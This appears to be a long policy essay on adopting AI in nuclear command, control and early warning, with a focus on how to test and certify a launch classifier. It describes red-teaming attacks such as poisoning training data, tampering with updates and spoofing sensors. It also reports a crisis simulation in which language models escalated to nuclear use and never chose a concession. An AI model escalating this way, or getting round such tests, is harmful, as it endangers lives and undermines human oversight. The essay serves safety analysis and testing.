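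In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, who runs a consultancy and formerly worked on these issues at the Pentagon, argued that AI suits almost the entire NC3 system except automated weapons release. She admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate. Her opponent, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted AI kept out of nuclear decision-making. By the end, their views were closer than these positions suggest. Mineiro thought AI most useful in early steps such as planning and identifying objects, and less appropriate near the decision to strike back. Scharre accepted image recognition that locates mobile missile launchers.

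Scharre rejected one warning tool outright, a system that would predict a surprise attack. A year earlier, Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, had listed better early warning among the possible benefits of AI. These positions are compatible because there is test data for detecting a rocket already in flight, which depends on physics, but almost none for predicting an attack, which depends on intentions.

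The sharpest disagreement is over execution. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, Russia's "Dead Hand", because new weapons leave too little time to respond. Depp and Scharre answer that making US retaliatory forces harder to destroy is a safer way to meet the same danger.

### The case for adopting early

The United States is replacing its nuclear command equipment now, and what it installs may last for decades. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. If a new ground station doesn't store its raw sensor data, nobody will be able to train a classifier on that data later or investigate why one failed. This is a reason to make design decisions early, but not to rely on AI early. Engineers can store the data, keep satellite and radar channels separate, and leave a connection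 for a future tool without installing one.

The second argument is about time. In the debate, Mineiro estimated that there are about 25 to 30 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile, and argued that faster analysis would leave more of that time for human judgment. If software cut the analysis from four minutes to one, the president would gain three minutes. Workshop participants feared the opposite, because quick analysis may encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also noted that governments can gain time in other ways. Lin's example is scrapping missiles in silos, which would remove the need to launch them before an attack destroys them. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and the best alternative, and the workshop recommended making it before any adoption.

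Mineiro also argued that machines are better than people at finding patterns in petabytes of data. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Whether AI reduces or adds to what officers have to read depends on the tool. A classifier reduces it by discarding false tracks, but a language model that drafts ten more assessments an hour adds to it.

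Political pressure to adopt AI early comes mostly from rivalry. Mineiro said that Russia and China had invested heavily in AI, and workshop participants observed that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing AI in nuclear systems. How far this rivalry justifies early adoption depends on how much advantage a lead would bring.

### The case for waiting

Scharre's main objection was that AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data. A system could therefore seem reliable through years of peace, earn the officers' trust and fail in the first real crisis. Scharre contrasted this with self-driving cars, which developers could improve on the roads where the cars would later be used, though with some accidents. Nuclear warning systems can't be tested in the same way. AI has advanced enormously since the debate, but this objection has weakened less than most because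 even a more capable model has no record of a nuclear attack to learn from.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. The models were playing national leaders in a game, so the result is weak evidence about a launch classifier. It is better evidence about AI that recommends courses of action, and a reason to leave that use until last.

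Developers also release new models faster than testers can evaluate them. If testing took a year and the developer released a new model every month, the approved version would be twelve releases behind when it entered use. The warning centre would have to choose between an old model and an untested one.

One reason to wait is the lack of official guidance, which the government could fix by itself. In 2024 Depp and Scharre listed questions that the Pentagon had not answered. May an officer pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without also examining the data? Should every important AI output need confirmation from a second model, built differently and trained on other data? If software detects fuel flowing into a missile, should the screen show "fueling" or "preparing to launch"? They argued that early answers would speed up sound adoption, because developers would know what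 to build.

Thirteen months later, the workshop participants still knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* likewise finds that the promise of a human in the loop is not backed by agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. The participants thought there was a "narrow but valuable window" for setting rules before pressure to deploy became strong, because much of the existing system is too old to run modern AI.

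In 2024, Scharre and Depp urged Washington to seek commitments from other nuclear powers, and could cite only rumours of an agreement with China. When they reviewed their article in June 2026, they could point to China's public agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, which they called a valuable first step. They had also warned in 2024 of "creeping automation" in nuclear operations, but now judged that nuclear AI was a low priority for the Pentagon compared with planning, intelligence and office work. This suggests that the window may stay open longer than the workshop feared. It also means that the Pentagon is buying and getting used to AI in neighbouring systems first, under rules not written for nuclear warning.

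### What the Pentagon's 2026 strategy requires

Those rules now strongly favour speed. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Secretary Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum sets several deadlines and incentives:

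- The department should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Every combatant command must appoint an official to lead AI integration, also within 30 days, and choose at least three projects to accelerate.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The barriers Hegseth wants removed include those in testing and certification.
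- Budget officials will review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3, so it contains no exemption for them. Hegseth addressed it to the commanders of all combatant commands, including STRATCOM. A classified annex might treat nuclear systems separately. Existing laws still apply, because the board cannot waive them. But the human-in-the-loop commitment and the Pentagon's instruction on nuclear surety are policies, and the board's waiver power as written seems to cover at least some of the requirements that implement them. There is no public sign that the board has used it that way.

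The strategy has a more immediate effect on the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal for joint risk assessments relied on this office to check STRATCOM's technical judgment. Hegseth instead told it to act as a "Wartime CDAO", rank AI projects by speed and impact, and report on them every month. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said in a speech that month that the office's measures of deployment speed would become benchmarks across the department. These duties would make it awkward for the office to tell STRATCOM to slow down.

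Scharre and Depp's review is somewhat reassuring, since it found that nuclear uses were still last in line five months after the memorandum. The 30-day target also suits some nuclear-related work well enough. A maintenance clerk, for example, can use a month-old language model with little danger. But the memorandum sets the same target for clerks and warning officers, and leaves it to others to notice that the risks differ.

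### Three ways to set the timing

A government can tie adoption to a fixed date, to a rival's progress or to conditions that the system must meet first. A fixed date is the easiest to budget for and enforce. President Kennedy's programme for locks on NATO's nuclear weapons had a deadline of August 1964, which made sense because engineers largely understood the locks' design. With a trained model, the date may arrive before anyone knows whether the model works, and officials who have promised to meet it will be tempted to lower the standard. Fixed dates suit maintenance tools, because a technician can switch them off the next day.

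One weakness of matching a rival's adoption of AI is that the adoption is almost impossible to observe. Satellites can count silos, but Lin points out that even an inspector standing beside a computer cannot tell what it does without seeing the code running on it. A state that tries to match its rival will therefore often be acting on rumour. The rival may also have different needs. If China adopted a launch classifier because its leaders feared losing their missiles on the ground, the United States, with submarines at sea, would not need one for the same reason.

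Conditions deal directly with the question of whether the tool is safe enough. For the classifier, they might include the following:

- Officers can still see the satellite and radar tracks separately.
- A named senior official has chosen the cut-off score.
- The warning centre has practised working full shifts without the classifier.
- No simpler change would bring the same improvement.
- Independent testers have confirmed the error rates.

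The drawback is that officials can use conditions to avoid ever deciding, or treat them as a formality and waive them when in a hurry. A deadline would help prevent endless delay. By a set day, a named official would have to approve the classifier, reject it or explain the delay, but could approve it only if it met every condition. To prevent easy waivers, only someone outside the office that wants the tool could have the power to grant them.

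### When two states race

A small game can show the logic of the argument from rivalry. Suppose that two states each choose between waiting and adopting AI early. A state gains 3 points if it alone adopts and loses 3 if it alone waits. Each state that adopts early also adds a risk of accidents, which lowers both states' scores by 2 points, because a false alarm in one country could start a war that destroys both. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. In each cell, State A's result comes first.

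| | State B waits | State B adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **State A adopts early** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B waits, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by waiting. If B adopts, A gets −4 by adopting and −5 by waiting. A therefore does better by adopting, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both adopt and get −4 each, although each would get 0 if both waited.

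If its rival waits, a state benefits from adopting only if the gain from leading is greater than the harm to itself from accidents. If its rival adopts, the state benefits from adopting too only if the loss from trailing is greater than that harm. Neither comparison includes the harm done to the other state, so both states can choose sensibly given their own interests and still produce a result that neither wants.

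Secure retaliatory forces can remove the dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable essay, argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. If both states have such forces, a lead in AI may be worth only 1 point and trailing may cost only 1. If its rival waits, a state then gets −1 from adopting and 0 from waiting. If its rival adopts, it gets −4 from adopting and −3 from waiting, so both states wait. A higher estimate of the harm from accidents has the same effect. With the original gains and losses, raising the adopter's own accident cost from 2 to 4 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does.

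A third possibility seems the most realistic for many military technologies. Suppose that leading gains a state only 1 point but trailing still loses it 3. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, it adopts if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be adopting, and otherwise it waits. Its beliefs about the other state then matter more than what that state is doing. The workshop participants worried that states would assume the worst about each other's automation. Since neither can inspect the other's software, a false rumour could start the race.

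The game also treats AI as a single thing, although how much a state loses by trailing its rival differs greatly between uses. A state is no worse off in a crisis if its rival maintains trucks more efficiently. If the rival's warning system becomes more accurate, the state may even benefit, because the rival is less likely to launch by mistake. The race logic applies best where AI threatens the other side's forces, for instance by finding its submarines. Lin warns that this could increase the temptation to strike first. The sensible response is usually to protect the submarines, which a faster launch classifier at home would not do.

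### Automation as a threat

The ranking so far assumes that governments want to avoid errors, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a reason to accept them. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The threat may become more believable if a leader hands the decision to a computer that would launch regardless of retaliation. A state might then adopt the most dangerous use first, partly because the target would fear a malfunction.

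Their evidence comes from three survey experiments, which *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports in full. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would give the order, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack.

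The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British citizens to read one version or the other. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% in the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

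In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament answered questions about both versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. But they rated the two threats equally credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in each case, and saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that the members found either explicit threat more credible than an ambiguous one. For politicians, making the threat explicit therefore seems to have mattered more for credibility than automating it.

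Only the first of the three experiments found both that automation made the threats more credible and that it made respondents more willing to back down, though the August 2026 article summarises all three this way. The politicians became more cautious without finding the threat more credible, contrary to the theory that automation works by making threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

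A larger objection is that the scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Putin could announce an automated launcher without building one, and NATO governments would have to guess whether it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could add some pressure, but they leave testing this to future research. They also acknowledge that leaders may hate to give up personal control, and the record of Soviet and Chinese command supports this. Even in the survey, between 42% and 47% of the public in the first experiment still supported defying the threat despite the automation.

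Schwartz and Horowitz advise governments to prepare for an adversary that might build an automated launch system, but they do not recommend that anyone build one. Copying the adversary's system would be poor preparation. In the Estonian scenario, a British or American automated launcher would leave the Russian one switched on and add a second machine that could misclassify an ordinary air patrol as an attack.

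## How to test and certify a system before it is relied on

Before officers depend on the example launch classifier, somebody has to find out how often it is wrong and whether they would notice. The work has seven steps:

1. State what officers may use the classifier for and how often it may fail.
2. Test the software.
3. Test it with its operators, under stress.
4. Attack it.
5. Run it beside the old system.
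6. Certify it, meaning that a named official finds in writing that it meets the requirements.
7. Repeat the tests after each update.

Most testing and certification is ordinary engineering practice. Nuclear warning systems are harder to test because their most serious failures are extremely rare and nobody can stage a real attack as a trial.

### The permitted use and the acceptable failure rate

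The same device can be safe for one use and unsafe for another. The robotics researcher Andrew Fishberg gives the example of satellite navigation in a chapter of the CSIS collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025). A good receiver is accurate to within three metres 95% of the time. That is enough for a driver looking for a street, but not for a self-driving car that must determine which lane it is in.

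Tests that justify letting officers use the classifier to rank tracks for examination do not justify letting them report an attack on the basis of a high score. Ranking is a narrower permission, because officers still look at every track.

The acceptable failure rate should be stated as at least two numbers, one for false alarms and one for missed attacks, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show either. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, cite a claim that an Indian AI targeting system was 94% accurate in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, and point out that this could mean one wrong strike in 17. A launch classifier with the same accuracy would make 600 errors in 10,000 events. A program that never raised an alarm would miss every attack but still be almost 100% accurate, because almost nothing the sensors detect is an attack.

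Officials also have to set the error rates for each type of missile. Fishberg cites a theorem showing that an imperfect classifier cannot have equal error rates of every kind across groups unless what it detects is equally common in each group. The proportion of launches that are attacks is unlikely to be the same for land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Officials therefore have to choose which errors to accept for each type, and an average over all missiles would not show what they chose.

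### What an alarm would mean

A low false-alarm rate does not make an alarm believable. This example uses assumed numbers to show the arithmetic. Sensors report 10,000 events a year for the classifier to judge, and each event has a one in 100 million chance of being an attack. The classifier detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once per 100,000 events.

Among ten billion such events, about 100 would be attacks, and the classifier would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its roughly 100,099 alarms would be real. Even though the classifier gives a false alarm only once in ten years, an officer who sees an alarm should think it about 1,000 times more likely to be false than true.

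In a severe crisis, an attack might be 1,000 times more likely, so that one event in 100,000 is an attack. The classifier would then detect 99,000 attacks among the ten billion events and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about half the time, even though the software had not changed. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate and estimate the detection rate, but estimating the chance of an attack remains the political judgement described earlier.

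### How many tests are enough

Testers can check the false-alarm rate with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which there is a 5% chance of *n* clean trials. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n* gives about 3/*p*. Showing that the classifier's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials if there are no false alarms, or about 474,000 if there is one.

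At 10,000 real events a year, collecting 300,000 trials would take 30 years. Testers can go faster by replaying recorded sensor data, if the military kept it, but the recordings must show different events. If testers replay 1,000 launches 300 times each with small changes, they will learn a lot about how the system handles those launches but little about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

Makers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Fishberg puts the risk of death for human drivers at roughly one in a million per hour, so showing that a car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years.

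Showing that the classifier misses fewer than one attack in 100 takes only about 300 trials without a miss. But with no real attack on record, testers have to simulate all 300, and the classifier may have learned the quirks of the simulator instead of the behaviour of real missiles. Using simulators built by separate teams for training and testing would expose some of these errors, but not a mistaken belief about enemy missiles that both teams share.

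### What engineers can prove

Because testing cannot establish very low failure rates, Fishberg recommends formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets stated requirements. Bridge builders do something similar. They turn a loose aim, such as carrying industrial traffic, into a precise one, such as holding a hundred 80,000-pound trucks spread across the span. They then use equations for steel and soil to show that the design meets it, rather than piling weight on the finished bridge to see whether it collapses. Once the bridge is built, they inspect it to check that their assumptions hold.

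For the classifier, engineers might try to prove that a 1% change in measured heat never moves a score by more than 0.05, or that losing radar data never raises a score. Such a proof covers every input within its assumptions, including those no tester thought of. It can also simplify maintenance. If the proof assumes only that a sensor's readings stay within a certain margin of error, engineers who replace the sensor must check that margin instead of running the 300,000 trials.

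Fishberg acknowledges that a proof is only as good as its model and requirements. Engineers can define a 1% change in heat, but they have no equation for an attack. The proof also does not cover natural phenomena that the model leaves out.

Fishberg sorts AI for nuclear command into six levels, from classical signal processing at level 0 to automated launch at level 5. The example classifier belongs at level 1, machine learning applied to numerical sensor data, where strong proofs are possible, although methods for certifying neural networks are still new. Levels 2 to 4 cover systems that summarise information, recommend strategies or do both. Nobody can write down a mathematical test for a fair summary, so Fishberg would rely on outputs that explain their reasoning, rival analyses and independent audits. These give weaker assurance than proofs, and Fishberg thinks low confidence in such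 systems is justified for now.

### Two checks that share a weakness

Suppose the two-sensor rule counts an alarm only if the classifier and a separate radar check both raise it, and each gives a false alarm once in 100,000 events. If their failures are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same event once in ten billion events (100,000 × 100,000).

Suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that affects both checks, such as a shared clock or the same faulty training data. Those failures alone occur once in a million events, which makes a joint false alarm 10,000 times more frequent. The table uses the same assumed peacetime numbers as before.

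| Arrangement | False alarms | Average time between them | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100,000 events | 10 years | 0.1% |
| Two checks, independent | 1 in 10 billion events | 1 million years | 99% |
| Two checks, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1 million events | 100 years | 1% |

An officer who believes the checks are independent would be 99% sure of an attack when the correct probability is 1%. Requiring both checks to detect an attack also means missing more real attacks. If each detects 99% of attacks, the two together detect about 98%.

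Testers are unlikely to discover the tenth of failures that the checks share by counting failures, because showing that a joint failure happens less than once in a million events would take three million trials without one. They have to look for common causes by tracing where each check gets its data, who wrote its software, what data it was trained on and which cables carry its output. The numbers in the table also support the earlier argument against merging satellite and radar data in one model.

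### Three false alarms

With the assumed numbers, the classifier would give one false alarm in ten years. The real American system produced two serious false alarms within seven months, in November 1979 and June 1980, and the Soviet system produced one in September 1983.

| Date | What failed | Who caught it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Data simulating a Soviet attack ran on NORAD's live computers | Officers who checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles | The Air Force built a separate site for testing |
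| June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages from NORAD to other command posts | Officers who saw that the counts made no sense and that the sensors showed nothing | Engineers added checks for corrupted messages |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | The Soviet Union later compared the warnings with data from a satellite in a different orbit |

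The American alarms set off military preparations before officers stopped them. In 1979, fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines.

Testers have to examine the whole chain, including training modes, message formats and displays, because a test of how well a program tells missiles from other objects would not have found either American fault. The 1979 data looked like a real attack, and the 1980 error entered after the sensors, in equipment that passed on their results. The Soviet fault was a failure to tell missiles from other things, but such a test would have revealed it only if the test data contained the unusual alignment of satellite, sun and cloud that caused it.

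Petrov had much less separate evidence to consult than the American officers did. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, his screen showed five missiles at the system's highest confidence level. He doubted the warning because he knew how the satellites worked and that they could fail, and because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Had he reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and the ground radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore overstate the danger when they write that a report from him would have made Soviet retaliation almost certain.

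Nazir and Imtiaz also describe a design called default-to-delay, in which unusual inputs make the system slow down instead of raising a faster alert. Testers could check this by feeding the classifier unusual inputs and seeing whether it flags them as unfamiliar or gives them a confident score. An enemy could trigger the delay on purpose, just as it could make two models disagree.

### Testing the people who use it

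The software's error rates are little help in predicting what officers will do with its output. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risk recommends testing systems with operators in conditions close to real use, such as fatigue, distraction or pressure.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how about 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to such advice. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested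 or still in training, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answer, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

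Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets adopted its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the comparison group 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

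The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier AI rounds, and the public did so in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion but admit that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of rounds, the figures may even include people who already agreed with the AI. Still, rejecting correct information can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

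These results are some evidence that training helps, but they do not prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The task also differs from work in a nuclear warning centre, where an officer may watch a screen for years without seeing a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with unreliable ones. A better classifier could therefore make officers worse at catching its mistakes, and if it raised only one false alarm every ten years, most officers would never see one.

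Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Such errors may be the greater danger with the classifier, because officers who have stopped opening low-scoring tracks will miss an attack that it scores at 0.1.

A more realistic test would put working crews through full shifts in a copy of the warning centre. Testers would insert false alarms and missed attacks without notice, some at four in the morning. By the rule of three, crews would have to catch about 300 inserted errors without missing any to show that they overlook fewer than one in 100. That would be expensive but possible. The copy must have no connection to the live system, or the test could repeat the accident of 1979.

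### Attacking the system

Failure rates are calculated as if events arrive by chance, but an enemy can choose events that make the system fail. A classifier that errs on one ordinary event in 100,000 might err every time on a decoy built to fool it. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and try a range of known attacks on the system and its operators. They might poison the training data so that the classifier ignores missiles with a particular heat pattern, alter an update on its way to the warning centre, or feed false signals to a sensor.

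Testers should also try to exploit the officers' habits. Without causing any software failure, an enemy could trigger a harmless alarm every night for a month, until the crew expected every alarm to be harmless.

If testers do not break the system, this shows only that they did not manage it with the time, skill and access they had, so a useful report would state all three. A team that spent two weeks without seeing the code has shown much less than one that spent six months with a full copy of the model. Testing with a full copy matters because a foreign intelligence service might steal one.

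### A crisis game for language models

A language model that recommends actions is harder to test than a classifier because nobody knows the right answer to compare its advice with, but testers can still study how it behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

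Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession. The AI Frontiers article mentioned earlier put nuclear use at 95% of crises, but in Payne's main results 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats.

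The most useful finding for testers is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged the model cautious.

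The simulation's percentages describe three models in one game and can't be used to predict how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Nobody could die, every game produced a winner, each pair of models met only six times, and no people played the same game for comparison. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore overstate the result when they write that the simulation proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

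The experiment is good evidence that a model may behave differently when conditions change. Before certifying an advisory model, testers should try it with and without a deadline, from winning and losing positions, and with the same facts worded differently. If rewording alone changes the recommendation, officers should not treat it as a judgement about the facts.

### Running it beside the old system

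After these tests, the classifier can run on live data while its scores stay hidden from the officers. Testers can then compare its answer for each event with those of the old system and the officers. This trial can reveal problems that recordings miss, such as late data or a new commercial rocket.

The trial cannot establish a very low failure rate. Two years without a false alarm would mean 20,000 events handled correctly, and by the rule of three, that shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 6,700 events. This would still allow up to 1.5 false alarms a year. The trial also provides no evidence about whether the system can detect an attack unless one happens during it.

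In a second phase, officers could record their own judgement of each track before seeing the classifier's score. Testers would learn how often the score changes officers' minds, and whether those changes are improvements. If officers rush their first judgements because they know a score is coming, they are already relying on the classifier. The old system should keep running after approval so that officers can return to it if the classifier fails.

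### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

All these tests examine parts of the system. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, proposes judging nuclear command as a whole by a single measure. States would agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example one in ten million per year, and each would have to show that its combination of people, AI and older equipment stays below that limit.

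The idea comes from nuclear power safety. American regulators once mainly prescribed equipment, such as backup safety features, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and the regulator expanded such research after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. In 1986 it set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan's example limit for accidental launch is ten times stricter. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop resembles the old prescriptions, because it specifies a safeguard without showing how much safer it makes the system.

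The main tool is an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. A tree for the classifier might assume that it raises one false alarm in ten years, that officers wrongly accept one false alarm in 100, that the radar check wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those, and that leaders wrongly order a launch in one in 20 of the cases that reach them. The yearly probability of a wrongly ordered launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20 million, which is below the ceiling. If automation bias leads officers to accept one false alarm in ten, the probability rises to one in two million, five times the ceiling, even though there is a human in the loop in both cases.

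The calculation is useful because it shows which safeguard matters most and what happens when that safeguard weakens. But there are several strong objections to treating the result as a limit that a state can prove it has met.

The most basic problem is that nobody can observe a rate this low. By the rule of three, direct proof would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. The figure can only be calculated by multiplying estimates, and some of these, such as how often leaders would wrongly order a launch, are little more than guesses. Saltini and Pan themselves say that the method deals poorly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture. Fishberg adds that multiplying a probability of "practically never" by the harm of an existential catastrophe no longer gives a satisfactory measure of risk.

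Multiplying the estimates also assumes that each one allows for the failures before it. If the officers accepted a false alarm because the score was high, and the radar operators saw the same score, the chance that the operators are also wrong may be one in ten instead of one in 1,000. That alone would make the combined chance of failure 100 times higher.

A nuclear command system has enemies who study its safeguards, which makes past failure rates a poor guide to future ones. A limit on the chance of accidental launch covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. A state could meet that limit by building a system that cannot launch, so it would need a second limit, on the chance that a proper order fails. Governments would probably keep both limits secret, which would make an international agreement on them very hard to verify.

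Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They would also keep layers of independent safeguards, as reactor regulators do. This suggests a more modest use for the ceiling, in which officials could use event trees to compare the warning centre with and without the classifier, and reject the classifier if it raises the risk under plausible assumptions. Such comparisons can show that a design which lets radar operators see the score is more dangerous than one which hides it, even if officials doubt that the true figure is one in 20 million.

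### The certificate and the next update

Whoever signs the certificate should approve a particular version of the classifier for a particular use. The certificate should give the error rates for each type of missile and the number of trials used to estimate them, list what testers did not examine, and set an expiry date. It should also state when officers must switch the classifier off, for example if a radar fails or a new type of missile appears.

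Certifying a system will change how officers behave. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But crews tested on an unproven classifier may trust it more once an official approves it, so testers should repeat some of the crew trials after approval.

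Fishberg notes that if safety rests on testing alone, any change to a system means starting the tests again. With 300,000 trials, each needing expert review, this would rule out frequent updates. The Pentagon's aim of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their release would not even leave time for a useful trial on live data. Testers can save effort by matching the tests to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
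|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Software, crew and attack tests, then a new trial on live data |
| Moving the cut-off score | The error rates and the crew tests |
| Redesigning the display | The crew tests |
| Replacing a sensor | The sensor's accuracy, and any proof that depends on it |
| Officers relying on the score for a new purpose | Everything, beginning with the permitted use |

When testing a retrained model, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded events and examine only the events where the two outputs differ. If the outputs differ on 40 events out of 300,000, experts can study all 40 in a few days. The developers must not have access to the recordings, because they could adjust the model until it passed. Testers also need to add new recordings regularly, because each round of results gives developers hints about what is in the set.

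Small updates can add up. If ten updates each change the classifier's judgement on a different 40 events, the tenth version differs from the certified one on 400 events, even though no single update looked important. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully certified version as well as with the one it replaces.

Some updates are urgent, such as a fix for a security flaw that an enemy may already know about. Until the fixed version has passed its tests, the safest course is to switch the classifier off and return to the old system. If a warning centre cannot work without the classifier for a few weeks, it already depends on it more than a certificate for ranking tracks would allow.

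## Buying AI from commercial companies

For most of the nuclear age, governments built their own command systems or ordered them from contractors with security clearances. The most capable AI models now come from a few commercial companies that sell mainly to businesses and the public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build these models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. It is therefore hard for either the buyer or the seller to judge alone whether a use is safe.

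The products also change much faster than military equipment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month or even every week (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). AI companies usually attach a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do with the product.

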